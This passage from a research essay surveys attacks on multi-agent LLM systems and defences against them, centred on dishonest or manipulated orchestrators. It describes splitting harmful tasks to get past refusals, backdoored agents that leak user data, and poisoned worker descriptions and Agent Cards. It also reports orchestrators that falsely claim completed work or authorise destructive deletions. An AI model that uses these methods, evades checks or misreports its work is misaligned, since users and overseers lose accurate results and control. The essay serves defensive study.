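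Their proof depends on an honest server. They say so in a footnote and mention a known remedy, which is to run several copies of the server. Two years later, *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (2019) noted that most research had ignored hostile servers, and proposed a method that doesn't depend on trusting any individual machine. Assuming an honest server had allowed progress on hostile workers without hiding the problem of hostile servers.

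A parameter server applies a fixed formula, so honest copies with the same inputs should produce the same output. Two honest copies of an LLM orchestrator can produce different plans that are both faithful, so a mismatch does not prove that one is faulty. An orchestrator also makes far more decisions than a parameter server, so assuming it is honest makes the mathematics easier but leaves out a larger share of what can go wrong.

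### How SecMAS chooses a reply

*Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2026) points out that if an orchestrator accepts one worker's reply without checking it against others, whoever controls that worker controls the result. The orchestrator can send the same subtask to several workers, but then it needs a safe way to choose among their replies. SecMAS, the aggregation rule by Wang and colleagues, addresses this by adapting Krum from numbers to text.

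Wang and colleagues first built an attack to show how badly existing rules do this. In their response manipulation attacks (ReMA), the attacker tests replies on an imitation of the target system. In each round, one LLM writes candidate replies for the hostile workers, a stand-in manager combines them with honest replies, and another LLM scores the outcome and suggests improvements. After up to 15 rounds, the attacker sends the replies that worked best.

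SecMAS counters this by favouring replies that agree with many others. Suppose that a group of $m$ workers contains at most $f$ hostile ones. An embedding model turns each reply into a list of numbers, or vector, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The rule then calculates the cosine similarity $s^{kl}$ between every two replies $k$ and $l$, which is 1 when their vectors point the same way. The neighbours of reply $k$, written $N^k$, are the $m - f - 2$ other replies most similar to it. Its score is the sum of those similarities:

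$$S(r^k) = \sum_{l \in N^k} s^{kl}.$$

The manager takes the reply with the highest score as the answer to the subtask.

The number of neighbours limits collusion. For any hostile reply, at most $f - 1$ other replies are hostile. If $m$ is at least $2f + 2$, a hostile reply needs at least $f$ neighbours, so at least one must be honest. Hostile workers then cannot win just by agreeing with each other, because the winning reply must also resemble an honest one. This condition is slightly stricter than an honest majority.

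### An example with five replies

Suppose the personnel assistant had five database agents, three honest and two hostile, and asked each for Mark's department. The honest replies are worded differently, with pairwise similarities between 0.88 and 0.92. The hostile replies are identical, so their similarity is 1.00, and each has a similarity of 0.60 to every honest reply. These numbers are invented.

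With $m = 5$ and $f = 2$, each reply has only one neighbour. In the last column, a fourth honest agent, D, joins the group, which gives each reply two neighbours.

| Reply | Sender | Score with five replies | Score with six replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Mark works in Engineering" | Honest | 0.92 | 1.83 |
| B: "He is in Engineering" | Honest | 0.92 | 1.81 |
| C: "The Engineering department" | Honest | 0.90 | 1.78 |
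| D: "Mark's department is Engineering" | Honest | – | 1.80 |
| X: "Mark works in Sales" | Hostile | **1.00** | 1.60 |
| Y: "Mark works in Sales" | Hostile | **1.00** | 1.60 |

With five replies, the hostile pair wins even though most workers are honest, because each hostile reply needs only the other's support. With six, each hostile reply also needs the support of an honest neighbour, so both score below every honest reply, and reply A wins.

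### What the theorem and the tests show

The main theorem puts a limit on how far the chosen reply can be from the correct one. Let $\mathbf{e}$ be the vector of the chosen reply and $\mathbf{e}^*$ that of the correct answer, and let $\sigma$ measure how widely the honest replies scatter around the correct answer. Then for any $\epsilon > 0$,

$$\Pr\big(\cos(\mathbf{e}, \mathbf{e}^*) > 1 - C^2\epsilon\big) > 1 - m\exp\left(-\frac{\epsilon^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad C = 1 + 2\sqrt{\frac{m-f-2}{m-2f-1}}.$$

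With five workers, two of them hostile, the denominator in $C$ is zero, so the theorem does not apply. With ten workers, two of them hostile, $C^2$ is about 10.2. If every honest reply then has a similarity above 0.99 to the correct answer, the chosen reply's similarity will exceed roughly 0.90. With six workers, this lower bound falls to 0.85. A second theorem limits how similar the chosen reply can be to a particular wrong answer the attacker wants.

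The theorem assumes that honest replies cluster around the truth. If the honest workers all rely on the same outdated database, SecMAS will probably pick their shared mistake. Similar wording also doesn't guarantee a correct answer, since two payment instructions can differ by only one digit of an account number. Krum has a comparable weakness. *Fall of Empires* (2019) proved that, under certain conditions, an attacker who knows the honest gradients can make Krum choose a gradient that points the wrong way. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks might succeed against SecMAS when honest replies vary a lot in quality.

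Their tests used 500 tasks in education, finance, healthcare, law and news. In each test, two of the ten workers in one group were hostile. ReMA's success rate against existing aggregation rules reached 100% in some settings. An attacker that didn't know the honest replies, the aggregation rule or the manager's LLM still caused wrong answers on 61% of the news tasks when the manager simply summarised the replies. Against SecMAS, the best-informed attacker succeeded on at most 2% of tasks in any field. Without an attack, SecMAS's answers were about as good as those of the other rules.

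The developer has to guess $f$, and SecMAS became vulnerable when the guess was too low, with $f$ set to 1 and two hostile workers present. The researchers recommend setting $f$ to $m/2 - 1$, the highest value the theorem allows, because raising it barely affected answer quality. The rule cannot help a group with only one worker, as in the actual personnel assistant, and ReMA always succeeded against such groups.

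These results are strong, but GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the tasks and reference answers, powered the attack and judged whether it had succeeded. Although another model checked the reference answers, a blind spot in GPT-5.6 Sol could still affect several stages.

### When the manager does not apply the rule

Both theorems are about $y_i = \mathcal{A}(R_i)$, the reply that the rule selects for one subtask. In the example with six replies, the rule selects "Engineering". A compromised manager can record "Sales" instead. It can also apply the rule correctly and then write "Sales" in its final answer, $y = \hat{a}(t, G_h)$, which neither theorem covers. Or it can ask about a different employee called Mark, in which case six honest workers will agree on a correct answer about the wrong employee.

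Any of these failures can give the user a wrong answer even if all six workers are honest and the proven bound on the selected reply holds.

A developer can close part of this gap by taking the selection away from the manager's LLM. SecMAS needs only an embedding model and some arithmetic, so an ordinary program can calculate the scores and record the winner. The LLM could then no longer override the selection, but it would still perform its other duties, so most of the six would be as unprotected as before.

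### Simplification and overclaiming

A theorem can legitimately depend on an honest orchestrator, but the paper should state that condition and explain what happens if it fails. Blanchard and colleagues came close to doing this in a two-sentence footnote. Recent security papers do it in more detail. *PerMIT* (2026), which protects agents' long-term memory, describes some components as "isolated from the attacker, not assumed benign", and its main theorems hold even if the components that read the memory misbehave. *CONTINUITY* (2026), on combining security controls for agents, lists its trusted parts and explains that a stolen root key defeats every guarantee based on that key, whereas a stolen key for one stage does less damage. *SecureClaw* (2026) has a table showing which guarantees fail if an attacker compromises each trusted part.

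Wang and colleagues overclaim when they conclude that multi-agent systems can be defended against malicious agents as long as these are a minority. The example with five replies shows that a minority can still win, and the conclusion also omits the condition that the manager is honest. A more accurate version would be that the reply chosen for a subtask is probably close to the truth if the group has at least $2f + 2$ workers, at most $f$ of them are hostile, the honest replies are close to the truth, and the manager applies the rule. If the manager is dishonest, SecMAS guarantees nothing about the answer the user receives.

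## What a dishonest orchestrator could do

An orchestrator can defeat SecMAS by ignoring the reply that the rule selects, but it can also cheat in many other ways. Each of the six duties rules out a different attack, and in most of these attacks the workers still behave as they should.

### Six ways to sell the wrong hotel

In the example of the travel website that earns commission from some hotels, one motive can explain every breach. Suppose a traveller asks the website's orchestrator for the cheapest quiet hotel with free cancellation near a conference centre. The website has set up the orchestrator to favour a noisy, more expensive hotel that pays a high commission.

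| Duty broken | Attack | What a worker can see | What the traveller can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful planning | The search leaves out the word "quiet" | A sensible search request | A hotel, with no mention of noise |
| Fair choice of workers | The search goes to an agent that lists only hotels paying commission | An ordinary job, or nothing at all if another agent got the work | A hotel, but not the agents that the orchestrator passed over |
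| Truthful instruction | The orchestrator tells the booking agent that the traveller accepted a non-refundable rate | A claim that it cannot check | A non-refundable booking, once it is too late |
| Limited delegation of authority | A question about room prices goes to the hotel's own agent with the traveller's whole travel history | More data than the question needs | Nothing, or an oddly high price |
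| Faithful combination of results | The answer omits a worker's report about a nightclub next door | Its own report, but not the answer | An answer with no sign of a gap |
| Truthful reporting and logging | The orchestrator says it compared 40 hotels after looking at two | Its own part of the work | A reassuring summary |

A defence that inspects only workers checks whether each of them did its job properly. If the orchestrator distorts the plan, every worker still passes this check. For example, if the orchestrator leaves out one of a traveller's conditions, the search agent still returns accurate results for the search it received. The traveller has the best chance of noticing, because the missing condition appears only in the original request.

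A favoured accomplice can pass inspection too, because it may be an honest agent with a short list of hotels. If the accomplice is hostile, the manager's choice of workers can undermine a defence like SecMAS. Its guarantee holds only if the hostile workers in the group stay within a limit, but the manager picks the group and could choose one with a hostile majority. The tests by Wang and colleagues do not cover this case.

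False instructions make inspection misleading because an honest worker carries out the harmful act. The booking record shows the booking agent choosing the non-refundable rate. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* lists getting a benign agent to act for a malicious one as a goal for attackers, which defeats detection methods that trace an action to the agent that performed it. Withheld context is even harder to spot because the message may contain nothing false.

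Excess permissions are the only breach that a worker might notice directly. But the worker would have to know what the job required, and a hostile worker has no reason to report them. An inspector that checks whether workers stay within their permissions will find no violation, because the orchestrator granted the excess permissions.

The last two attacks happen after the workers have finished. *Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (2026) tested several attacks on teams of trading agents in which a risk manager makes the final decision. An attacker who changed the risk manager's prompt did better than one who controlled nearly all the data entering the system, since no debate or check came after the risk manager. The paper does not attribute this result to the risk manager's role alone, because the malicious prompt also claimed special authority.

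An orchestrator can give a false report without using any workers. *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* records a run in which an orchestrator planned four searches but gave its final answer at the second step without running any of them, saying that it knew the answer from the literature. There was no worker activity to inspect. When workers have acted, their records could contradict a false report, but only if someone other than the orchestrator collects them.

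### Splitting a harmful task

Developers train LLMs to refuse harmful requests, but a model can refuse only what it recognises as harmful. A worker in a star network normally sees one subtask. If a dishonest orchestrator divides a harmful job into parts that each look ordinary, each worker has little reason to refuse its part.

*From Thinker to Society* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent security, sorts threats by three levels of autonomy: reasoning, acting through tools, and working in groups. At the second level, it notes that actions that seem harmless individually can cause severe damage together. The third level includes systems with managers and executors. An orchestrator in such a system could split a harmful series of actions among several workers so that no worker sees more than one action. The survey argues that fixing individual agents does not remove group-level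 risks like this, but it does not measure how often they arise.

In an earlier experiment, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, gave an attacker two models, a strong one that refuses harmful requests and a weaker one that often complies. One test used 300 pairs of programs and security flaws, and the attacker had to produce a working program that deliberately contained the flaw. The strong model, Claude 3 Opus, wrote an ordinary program from a prompt that didn't mention the flaw, and the weaker model, Llama 2 70B, then added it.

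GPT-4 judged the combination successful in 43% of cases. Llama 2 alone succeeded in 2% when it did the whole task at once and in about 3% when it did the two steps separately. Claude 3 Opus alone never succeeded either way, because it refused. The gain was smaller with Mistral 7B, a more compliant weak model, which succeeded in 24% of cases alone and 50% with Claude's help.

Splitting the job was therefore not enough in this test, because the second step was openly harmful and the attacker needed a model that would do it. An orchestrator whose workers run on different models can send the difficult but harmless parts to a capable worker and the harmful part to a permissive one. *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (2025) lists a similar threat, in which a jailbroken model (one whose safeguards an attacker has bypassed) does the part that the stronger model would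 refuse.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) removes the openly harmful step. Its benchmark contains 253 harmful tasks, which an LLM divided into six subtasks on average. The design keeps the capability needed for the harm and the details that make it harmful out of any single subtask. To check that each subtask looked innocent, the researchers showed it to three guard models (LLMs that classify text as safe or unsafe) without the full task or the neighbouring subtasks. They also compared the guards' labels with human judgements on 150 subtasks. A company that screens each worker's instructions separately also prevents its guard model from seeing the full task.

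*Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that researchers at the security group Talos found evidence of task splitting in attackers' prompt logs. Some attackers also got past safeguards by claiming to own the systems they were targeting, just as a dishonest orchestrator could give a worker false context.

Splitting a harmful task gets around the workers' refusals but not the orchestrator's. The orchestrator needs the whole task in order to divide it and reassemble the results, so an LLM orchestrator with working refusal training can still decline. The danger is greatest when the orchestrator's model has lost its safeguards or never had them.

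### An attacker at the hub

A central position also helps an attacker who can only argue. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali et al., 2026) compares an attacker at the hub of a star network with one at an outer position (a leaf) and one in a network where every agent talks to every other. It uses the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which sociologists developed to describe how people in a group change their opinions.

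Each agent $i$ has an opinion $b_i(t)$ in round $t$, written as a probability for each possible answer. It starts with a prior belief $s_i$. In every round it mixes that belief with its current opinion and the opinions of its neighbours:

$$b_i(t+1) = \gamma s_i + (1-\gamma)\Big[\alpha\, b_i(t) + (1-\alpha)\sum_j w_{ij}\, b_j(t)\Big].$$

Here $\gamma$ is the agent's stubbornness (the weight on its prior belief), $\alpha$ is the weight on its current opinion, and $w_{ij}$ is its trust in neighbour $j$. The trust weights add up to 1. The attacker has $\gamma = 1$, so its opinion never changes.

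If all the honest agents have the same $\gamma$ and $\alpha$, the long-run result depends on a single measure of how easily others sway them:

$$\psi = \frac{(1-\gamma)(1-\alpha)}{1-(1-\gamma)\alpha}.$$

With an attacker at the hub, each leaf ends up a fraction $\psi$ of the way from its own belief to the attacker's. In a network of $N$ agents, the attacker's share of the average final opinion is then

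$$r_{\text{hub}} = \frac{1}{N} + \frac{N-1}{N}\psi.$$

The first term is the attacker's own opinion and the second is its effect on everyone else. Trust weights do not appear because a leaf has no other neighbour to listen to. Attackers elsewhere have to compete with other neighbours for trust.

For example, if $\gamma = 1/3$ and $\alpha = 1/2$, then $\psi = 1/2$. The table gives the attacker's share for that case when agents trust all their neighbours equally. The last column has the success rates that Abedini and colleagues measured with real LLMs.

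| Attacker's position | Share with 6 agents | Share as the network grows without limit | Measured success rate with 6 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub of a star | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Fully connected network | 0.31 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Leaf of a star | 0.23 | 0 | 0.24 |

The first and last columns measure different things and look alike only because of the invented values of $\gamma$ and $\alpha$. The middle column matters more for orchestrators. Adding enough honest agents leaves a hostile leaf with almost no influence, but a hostile hub keeps half.

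For the measurements, six agents discussed multiple-choice questions for ten rounds. One agent, the attacker, was told to defend a randomly chosen wrong answer and rebut the others. The researchers repeated this with six model families, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-235B. They used 100 questions from CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday reasoning, and 100 from ToolBench, which tests choosing the right software tool for a request.

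The experiment used only questions that all the honest agents answered correctly in the final round without an attacker. On those questions, the attack's success rate is the share of honest agents' answers that started out right and ended up wrong. The average rate was highest when the attacker was at the hub and lowest when it was at the leaf. This order held across the model families, although some were much easier to sway than others.

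The researchers fitted the equation to the probabilities that agents reported; the agents did not use it themselves. It explained between 85% and 98% of the variation, depending on the model and dataset. When the researchers fitted it only to the rounds up to the seventh and used it to predict the last three, it still explained between 77% and 97%. The equation is therefore a reasonable guide to how such discussions go.

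The study is a weaker guide to delegation, because its hub did not write a plan, choose workers, hand out permissions or combine results. All six agents worked on the same question, and the threat model explicitly had no central authority. A real orchestrator often doesn't need to persuade the workers, because it can replace their correct answer with its own. On the other hand, a worker with a narrow subtask and a database to consult may be harder to sway than an agent in a debate about common sense. The figure of 0.65 therefore shows that a central position helps with persuasion, but it does not measure the risk from a dishonest orchestrator.

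### Experiments with a hostile lead agent

Few published experiments put the attacker in an orchestrator that delegates work; researchers more often put it in a worker. *Kaer* (2026), a defence that revises plans safely, makes the file-reading agent malicious in every attack, and *The Show-Up Attack* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studies subagents that manipulate their supervisor. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 studies and looked closely at 22 that ran attacks and published their materials. Most of those attacks targeted single agents, and complex multi-agent systems received less attention. Baek and colleagues caution that this pattern in their selection may not hold for the whole field.

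Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2025) ran the most direct test in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors*. They built five small multi-agent systems with simulated tools and defined 238 harmful actions, such as adding malicious code to a program or emailing somebody a draft without permission. They made each agent the attacker in turn. The attacker had to keep playing its normal role while manipulating another agent into the harmful action. The researchers left out cases where the attacker could perform the action itself.

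Three of the systems have a lead agent and results for each role. The lead agents are a chief executive for programming, a chief editor for financial articles and a planner for travel. The table compares each lead agent's success rate with the range for the other agents.

| System | Target | Lead agent as attacker | Other agents as attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Programmer | 0.83 | 0.06–0.28 |
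| Programming | File browser | 1.00 | 0.33–0.67 |
| Programming | Actions on files | 0.72 | 0.10–0.17 |
| Programming | Agent that runs code | 0.00 | 0.00–0.50 |
| Articles | Editors | 0.88 | 0.09–0.94 |
| Articles | Writer | 0.68 | 0.18–0.41 |
| Articles | Image generator | 0.55 | 0.00–0.64 |
| Travel | Weather agent | 1.00 | 0.33–0.67 |
| Travel | Messaging agent | 0.77 | 0.35–0.54 |
| Travel | Ticketing agent | 0.36 | 0.27 |

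The lead agent was the most successful attacker in seven of the ten rows. Its advantage was largest in the programming system, where the other agents can communicate only with the lead agent, the chief executive. In the article system, the most successful attacker on the image generator was the editor, a middle manager that also delegates work, as one would expect if authority over other agents is what helps an attacker.

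The captions don't name the model that produced these figures, and rates such as 0.33, 0.67 and 1.00 suggest that some rows rest on very few harmful actions. The models in the study are also old, with GPT-4.1 among the newest. Still, the gap for the programmer and for actions on files is too wide to dismiss.

The experiment also covers only part of what an orchestrator can do. An attack counted as successful if the orchestrator got a worker to do something harmful, mainly through bad plans and misleading instructions. Nobody measured how often an orchestrator could alter a correct result or give a false report without the user noticing. Those attacks are probably easier because they need no cooperation from workers.

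### Hostile operators

An orchestrator can turn dishonest because of something it reads, or it can be dishonest from the start, most simply because its operator is hostile. *BOSSAI*, a November 2026 report by the security company Acronis, describes one person in Taiwan who ran 12 AI agents with separate, partly overlapping roles against hundreds of organisations in 11 countries. The operator broke into universities and emergency services and stole medical and personal data. Deccan Chronicle's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Dollars* (October 2026) reports on another attacker, who allegedly spent about $5,000 using agents to breach the websites of more than 100 companies.

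When a criminal is both operator and user, the orchestrator can plan faithfully and report truthfully to that person. It is most likely to break the duty of truthful instruction, because workers may refuse if they learn what the job is for. The travel website is also a hostile operator, but it cheats its own customer, so its orchestrator may break all six duties.

The BOSSAI case also shows that refusals can hinder an attacker. Commercial models helped to build the infrastructure but repeatedly refused to look for vulnerabilities or exploit them, and several asked for proof that the work was legal. The operator had to switch to locally run models with their refusal behaviour removed, which were less capable and made more mistakes. According to Acronis, it is unclear how the commercial models would have responded to a forged letter of authorisation. An operator who disguised the subtasks better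 might have met fewer refusals.

### Backdoored models

A well-meaning company can deploy a dishonest orchestrator if it builds on a model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that starts only when a trigger appears in the input. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained agents to send private user data to an outside server whenever a trigger appeared. In a customer-service test, training on 100 poisoned examples alongside about 4,000 clean ones produced an agent that leaked data in 97% of tasks with the trigger, while 40 poisoned examples had no effect. Backdoored agents completed their ordinary tasks about as well as clean ones, so normal performance tests would not expose them.

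The researchers also simulated a developer who downloads a backdoored model and trains it further on clean data. After thousands of clean examples, the attack still worked more than 90% of the time in customer service and every time in a web-browsing test. A detector that monitors the model's internal activity caught all the attacks, but it also flagged 97% of harmless customer-service tasks and all the harmless browsing tasks, so a developer would soon have to ignore it.

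These were single agents, most running on small models, so the results do not transfer directly to orchestrators. In a star network, a trigger on a web page reaches the orchestrator only if it survives a worker's summary. *BackdoorAgent* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that triggers often get lost even within a single agent's workflow. With a GPT-based model, triggers planted at the planning stage persisted in 44% of attacks, compared with 78% for triggers planted in memory. But an attacker who can put the trigger in the user's request does not need a worker to pass it on.

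### Misaligned aims

There is less evidence of orchestrators with harmful aims of their own. Nöther and colleagues recall that when Magentic-One, an orchestrated system from Microsoft, lacked extra safeguards during development, its agents tried to recruit human help and drafted freedom-of-information requests to complete their tasks. No attacker was involved. These plans broke the duty of faithful planning by adding steps nobody had asked for, but the agents were apparently still trying to finish the user's job.

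The agent that coordinated others during OpenAI's hacking tests in July 2026 is a clearer case of misaligned aims. But neither example shows an orchestrator in an ordinary product secretly working against its user.

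## How an honest orchestrator is misled when it chooses workers

A travel website can set up its own orchestrator to favour hotels that pay commission. A hotel chain can't configure somebody else's travel assistant, but it can offer a booking agent with a description that makes the assistant prefer that agent. The traveller then gets the wrong hotel, even though the assistant's developer is not at fault and nobody has tampered with the model.

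### What an orchestrator knows about its workers

An orchestrator usually knows a worker by its name, a few sentences of description and sometimes a label naming the model behind it. If the worker comes from outside, its provider writes most of this. Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, compares the situation to a market in which buyers cannot tell good products from bad ones. Worker $i$ has a true reliability $r_i$, the probability that its result is correct, and an advertised capability $a_i$. In current protocols $a_i$ is a yes or no, because a provider either lists a skill or doesn't. The orchestrator sees $a_i$ but never $r_i$, so a provider that pays for reliability looks the same as one that only claims it, and has little reason to keep paying.

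This argument is theoretical and offers no new measurements, but it explains why descriptions are weak evidence even when nobody is attacking. Models also have their own biases about labels. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026), models rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms, but when they had to choose one to rely on, they tended to choose the algorithm, even if the human experts had performed better.

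Attackers can exploit this dependence on text. *ToolTweak* (2025) describes an automatic attack that keeps rewriting a tool's name and description until agents prefer it. The attack raised the tool's selection rate from around 20% to as much as 81%, even though competing tools were equally capable.

Attackers can also mislead an orchestrator in other ways, for example by planting instructions in its planning material (an attack known as PlanFlip) or sending it false reports during the work. A worker's description takes effect earlier than either, because it is in place before any user makes a request. Registering one misleading description can therefore distort how the orchestrator handles every later request.

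### Deceptive resumes

Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Misleading the Planner through Deceptive Resumes*, studied an attacker who controls the description of one worker and nothing else. They assume that the orchestrator, its model, the workers and the tools all function as intended, and that the user's request is harmless. In their notation, the orchestrator turns a request $x$ and a set of worker descriptions $D$ into a plan:

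$$\pi = p(x, D).$$

The attacker cannot change $p$ or $x$, but it can edit one description, which replaces $D$ with $D'$. The same orchestrator then produces $\pi' = p(x, D')$. The plan determines the subtasks, their order, the worker for each one and the instructions that worker receives, so the edit can distort any of these.

The main test system had an orchestrator and seven workers, all running on the model DeepSeek-V3.2. The researchers chose the database worker as the newcomer. They kept its accurate description and added text meant to influence planning, which they wrote in eight versions. The tasks came from GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step questions that often require several skills, such as searching the web and reading documents.

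| Effect of the added text on the plan | Tasks solved | Tokens per task (thousands) | Seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original description) | 84% | 1,518 | 902 |
| Splits the task into too many parts | 69% | 1,562 | 1,912 |
| Merges everything into one part | 73% | 1,032 | 638 |
| Adds repeated checks | 57% | 3,218 | 1,769 |
| Overuses the command-line worker | 73% | 1,506 | 862 |
| Avoids the web-search worker | **37%** | 193 | 521 |
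| Demands exhaustive work | 67% | 2,043 | 1,252 |
| Omits results that later steps need | 73% | 1,454 | 887 |
| Commits to assumptions too early | 75% | 1,288 | 885 |

The success rates are all multiples of 1/51, so the test probably had 51 tasks. If so, the weakest attack reduced the number of correct answers by five, which could be partly due to chance, and the strongest reduced it by 24. The strongest attack also cut token use by 87%, so a company that monitored only its bills would have seen an improvement.

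One question asked how many more layers the language model BERT has than an earlier network. With the original descriptions, the orchestrator planned two web searches and a subtraction. When the text against the web-search worker was added, it gave the whole question to a reasoning worker, which had to supply both numbers without a search. When the text encouraging splitting was added instead, it planned seven subtasks, including a Python calculation to check the subtraction. The database worker appeared in neither altered plan, so anyone investigating it would have found a harmless worker that had done nothing.

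Yu and colleagues repeated three of the attacks with six different models as orchestrator. Each attack changed the plans in the intended direction every time, though by varying amounts. In OWL, another orchestrated system, the attack on the web-search worker reduced the share of tasks solved from 69% to 46%. An LLM judged most of the changes in the plans, but the success rates do not depend on those judgements.

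A marketplace cannot simply reject descriptions that look unusual, because a manipulative description looks much like ordinary marketing. In a sample of 32,000 descriptions from three public marketplaces, about 90% or more did not state what input the agent needs. On each marketplace, at least 23% contained material that did not describe the agent's functions, inputs, outputs or conditions of use.

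The researchers' defence, DescGuard, rewrites a description before the orchestrator sees it. It first removes emphasis, then keeps only statements about those four properties of the worker, and finally rewords them to concern that worker alone. For example, it keeps a request that callers supply a file path, as an input requirement, but removes advice about another worker. An LLM performs each stage and a separate LLM checks it. DescGuard raised the share of tasks solved under the attack on the web-search worker from 37% back to 84%. With harmless descriptions, the share fell only from 84% to 82%, or one task.

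DescGuard does not check whether a worker has the skills its provider lists. Yu and colleagues call it a best-effort mitigation, because an attacker could study the defence and write text that manipulates its LLMs.

### Agent Cards

The database worker in that experiment was a local component that the developer had registered. In the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol, an open standard that Google released in 2025, an orchestrator can consider agents its developer has never heard of. Each provider publishes an Agent Card, a structured file, at a standard address on its website. The orchestrator can download the card and give the agent work without a human having to look at the card.

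*We Have All the Cards* considers attackers who set up their own website or break into a legitimate provider's and replace its card. Either way, they control every free-text field on the card. The paper sorts their attacks into ten kinds, which broadly aim to influence the choice of agent, misrepresent what an agent can do, or hide the manipulation from security checks. In one of the subtler kinds, the attacker lists several skills that are harmless individually but dangerous together.

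The researchers checked 36.1 million internet domains for real cards and found only 310 valid ones. Two people rated each card independently and settled their disagreements. They classed 282 cards as benign, 27 as suspicious and only one as malicious. The malicious card advertised an agent for cryptocurrency analysis, and its marketing text included an instruction to rank that agent first.

The proposed defence, SecCard, screens cards before the orchestrator uses them. It checks their format, applies fixed rules that catch tricks such as disguised characters, and uses a separate LLM to judge their meaning. The researchers tested nine models as the judge. In one test, they made ten altered copies of each of 60 benign cards from the web, one for each kind of attack. GPT-5.5 caught 97% of the altered cards and wrongly flagged one of the 60 originals. Mistral Nemo, a small open model, caught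 only 34%. On a second set of 260 invented malicious cards, detection ranged from 26% to 92%.

Unaltered public cards were harder to classify. GPT-5.5 caught 25 of the 28 that human raters had called suspicious or malicious, but it also flagged 14 benign ones, so more than a third of its warnings were false alarms. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 but flagged nearly half of the benign cards, which would make it impractical as an automatic filter.

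These tests measured how well judges recognise bad cards, not how often a working orchestrator follows one. But *We Have All the Cards* cites an experiment by Deshmukh and colleagues in which altered cards redirected orchestrators to addresses an attacker controlled. In *A2ASecBench*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested the choice between cards more broadly by giving an agent one genuine card and ten malicious variations. They counted the attack as successful if the agent failed to identify the genuine card. The attack succeeded about 82% of the time on average across several models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 and Grok 4.

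An agent that picked one of the 11 cards at random would fail 91% of the time, so the models did only slightly better than guessing. This is good evidence that a card's text does little to help an orchestrator recognise an impostor, but weaker evidence that the malicious text was persuasive.

Li and colleagues also tested an agent whose card looked honest but which had hidden functions. They used a modified version of the official A2A demonstration, running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and it never detected the mismatch. The system's score on ordinary tasks fell from 0.85 to 0.68 in travel, from 0.87 to 0.60 in healthcare and from 0.96 to 0.75 in finance. Reading the card more closely could not have prevented this, because the problem was in the agent itself.

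### A label that decides who may delete files

An attacker may not need to write any text to mislead an orchestrator. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* tests what happens when only a worker's displayed identity is wrong. Its benchmark, TrustFork, has 1,890 tasks based on 30 scenarios, such as installing a poisoned add-on or reading a web page with planted instructions. The orchestrator has four workers and cannot inspect or change files itself. One worker has a private instruction to ignore the risk, carry out the attack or seek more authority, while the other three serve the user.

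Depending on the task, the orchestrator sees no worker identities, true identities or false identities. False labels may swap the names of two models, present a cheap model as a top one, or reverse which workers belong to the orchestrator's own model family. The researchers tested 16 systems that combined eight models from four families with three agent programs, OpenCode, OpenClaw and Pi. An LLM judge scored the 27,826 valid runs.

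In one run, a user asked an orchestrator running on GLM-5.2 to free disk space with an installed cache cleaner. The cleaner's script was dangerous because it deleted every directory named "cache". The family labels in the list of workers were reversed.

| Worker | Actual model | Family shown to the orchestrator | Job it received |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | GLM-4.7 | Different | Inspect without deleting |
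| B | GPT-5.6 Luna | Same | Delete files |
| C | Kimi K2.6 | Same | Check afterwards |
| D | MiniMax M2.5 | Same | None |

The run then went as follows.

1. The orchestrator asked A to inspect the cleaner. A read the script and recommended a cleanup of about 330 megabytes, without warning that the script was dangerous.
2. The orchestrator gave B the authority to delete. B cleared one program's cache and then deleted files in several other system directories.
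3. Only after the deletions did the orchestrator ask C to check the result. C found the protected files intact and one leftover log.
4. The orchestrator reported success and left the dangerous cleaner installed.

Worker A was the only one from the orchestrator's own model family, but it was labeled as coming from another family and never got permission to change anything. B came from a different family but was labeled as one of the orchestrator's own, and it got permission to delete. The permissions matched the labels rather than the actual models. A single run cannot prove that the labels caused this, since GLM-5.2 might have made the same choice with accurate labels.

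The averages for the eight systems in OpenCode are stronger evidence. When the true family labels were reversed, the share of tasks in which the risky worker received part of the job rose from 62% to 78%, and the share in which its response determined what the system did rose from 18% to 25%. The paper emphasizes a larger increase, from 26% to 75%, in the share of tasks in which the orchestrator obtained the risky response. It is hard to see how a worker could receive work in 62% of tasks but respond in only 26% unless the two figures count different things, so the smaller increases are safer to rely on.

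Even these may not be due entirely to the labels. Each scenario has 63 tasks, one for every combination of seven label settings, three risky goals and three rules on how many workers to consult. Each task uses only one of four line-ups of models, so tasks with true and reversed labels can differ in their workers as well as their labels, as some of the paper's paired examples do. A cleaner experiment would run every label setting with every line-up.

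### Intact but manipulated

The trusted orchestrator in *We Have All the Cards* is intact, meaning that its model, system prompt and software are as the developer left them. It is still manipulated if someone uses its input, such as a card, to steer its decisions.

In the notation of Yu and colleagues, trusting the machine that runs the orchestrator guarantees that $p$ is the right function but nothing about $D$, so it cannot guarantee the plan. A company could prove that the correct program ran on an untampered computer, and that proof would be just as valid for the runs in which the orchestrator stopped using its web-search worker.

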